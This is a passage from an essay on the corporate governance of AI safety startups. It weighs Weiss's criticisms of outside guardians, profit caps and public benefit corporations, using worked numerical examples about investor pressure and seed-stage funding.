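Weiss, a legal scholar at New York University, doubts that any of these structures works reliably. He mainly objects that formal control matters less than who the company cannot do without. Investors pay in stages, so a startup that is running out of money has to keep them happy whatever its charter requires. Companies such as Microsoft also supply computing power, and a star founder can threaten to leave. OpenAI's board, for example, tried and failed to remove Sam Altman.

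Even a perfect guardian of the public interest may give in to an investor's threat. In Weiss's model, a startup can add a safety feature that makes its product 10 points better for society, but its only investor threatens to close the company unless it releases the product immediately, without the feature. Closing the company is worth zero, so the guardian does better by giving in if the product still benefits society without the feature.

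| Value to society without the feature | Value with it | What the guardian does under pressure | Loss to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | −5 | Closes the company | 0 |
| −5 | 5 | Closes the company | 5 |
| 5 | 15 | Releases without the feature | 10 |

In the last case the guardian gives in for a good reason, because a slightly useful product is better than none. A guardian who refused every compromise could resist the investor but would also block products that do more good than harm.

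Kolter's committee delayed OpenAI's models without open conflict, which defenders of formal control can cite as evidence. But a delay is much easier to enforce than the dismissal of a popular chief executive, and OpenAI was not about to run out of money.

This objection applies fully to a seed-stage company. A founder with four months of runway and one interested investor has little bargaining power, even with a majority of the votes. A second funder or a longer runway may therefore protect the mission better than another clause in the charter. Access to computing is a smaller worry for most safety startups, because they can rent what they need from several suppliers.

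### Whether outside guardians know enough

A guardian with good intentions can still misjudge the risk. Weiss thinks outside directors reduce harm from conflicts of interest but may increase harm from incompetence. Founders know their technology far better than any part-time director. A suspicious guardian might block a product because the founders stand to profit from it, even if they are right that it is safe.

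The skills a guardian needs depend on the product. Anyone can see how bad it would be if an AI system that selects targets for nuclear missiles escaped human control, but a guardian needs technical knowledge to judge whether it might. With a music recommender, the hard part is understanding its effects on culture, since the system itself is easy to understand. Weiss concedes that guardians can do well where the technology is mature or the hard questions are about policy.

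The usual response is to appoint experts as overseers. Kolter is a professor of machine learning, Christiano has worked on alignment for years, and Apollo chose Kokotajlo. The OpenAI Foundation also has the right to see the company's research and models and talk to its staff. But experts with no staff of their own can examine only a small part of what a large company does.

A director of a ten-person company can talk to everyone in an afternoon. Weiss argues that founders' advantage is greatest at this stage, before there is a product to inspect, and he is probably right about technical questions. But Hobbhahn worries about which customers to serve and whether to move researchers onto a product, and an outsider who understands AI safety can judge those decisions quite well. This objection is therefore weaker for a small safety company than for a laboratory deciding whether a model is safe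 to release.

### Ways around a profit cap

A profit cap can restrain only investors who want profits from their shares. Technology companies often invest for other reasons, such as to get early access to a startup's work or to sell their own computing power. Deals that included technology companies supplied 89.7% of the money invested in generative AI startups in 2023. In a survey of 79 corporate investment arms that Weiss cites, only 11% put financial returns ahead of such strategic aims. An owner can also profit by selling services to the company, which a cap on profits from shares doesn't limit.

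A cap on payouts can lead an owner to oppose a safety measure. Suppose two people each own half of a company worth $100 million. A safety feature has an even chance of raising the company's value to $120 million, by preventing lawsuits, or lowering it to $90 million, because of its cost. On average the company gains $5 million, so an ordinary owner gains $2.5 million and votes for the feature. If the other owner's payout is capped at $50 million, that owner receives either $50 million or $45 million. This is an average loss of $2.5 million, so the capped owner has a financial reason to vote against the feature.

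Defenders can answer that a cap also has the simpler purpose of sharing an enormous fortune with the public, which it can do even if it never changes how an owner votes. Weiss recognises this purpose but does not count it as protection against unsafe decisions.

Few seed-stage companies should spend much time on caps. Most will never reach one, and a low cap would drive away the funds they need. In the earlier, cautious example of a $60 million seed fund, the best investment had to turn $3 million into $165 million, a return of 55 times. A cap of 100 times would allow that, but a cap of 20 times would limit the payout to $60 million, which is $105 million too little.

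### What ordinary directors may already do

Weiss thinks founders overrate the public benefit corporation (PBC), because directors of an ordinary Delaware company can already take safety seriously. They only need to believe that unsafe products are bad for business in the long run, which is easy to argue when accidents bring lawsuits and regulation. Courts rarely second-guess directors who are well informed and have no conflict of interest. Investors also seldom sue founders, since a reputation for doing so would deter other founders.

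An ordinary company can also bind itself by contract. Section 122(18) of Delaware's company law, a recent addition, lets a company promise certain shareholders that it will not take particular actions without the consent of a specified person or body. Founders could use this to give a safety-minded investor or an outside body a veto over, for example, ending a research programme. Courts have yet to test how far such promises can go, and the promises cannot override directors' basic duties.

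The best reply concerns acquisitions. Weiss accepts that once directors decide to sell an ordinary company for cash, they generally have to put the price for shareholders ahead of other interests. Directors of a PBC can still weigh the public benefit, so they have firmer grounds for choosing a lower bid from a buyer who would continue the safety work. This is important for a small safety company because its most likely route to success may be a sale to an AI developer.

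Neither legal form makes an indifferent board care about safety, which is why Not For Private Gain put more weight on nonprofit control and state supervision. Few seed-stage companies have a nonprofit parent, so for most founders the choice of directors matters more than the choice between the two forms.

### The price of an unusual structure

Unusual structures may also put off investors and staff. An investor who cannot influence a sale will want a lower price per share, and founders may work less hard if outsiders can dismiss them over a debatable safety question. A structure that needs a long explanation gives a busy venture capitalist a reason not to invest. Weiss adds that society loses too if useful AI products arrive later or not at all.

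A study Weiss cites counted 707 investments in Delaware public benefit corporations (PBCs) between 2013 and 2019, when venture capitalists made about 50,000 investments in total. This share, roughly 1.4%, does not show that investors avoid PBCs, since few founders may have chosen to form one. Recent experience suggests that PBC status alone does little to deter investors. Fulcrum's investors did not seem to care about it, Apollo turned money away, and &Truth raised $70 million. Weiss calls the PBC a minor departure from the usual form and directs most of his criticism at caps and outside control.

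Those stronger protections would be a burden for a small company. Anthropic planned for five trustees, while the median seed-stage company has four employees. A single mission director is much less of a burden, and investors who already care about safety may welcome one. Founders without such investors face a harder choice, because the terms that would best protect the mission are also the most likely to stop them from raising the round. They can still agree among themselves, before they meet any investor, which changes of plan they would refuse to make for money.
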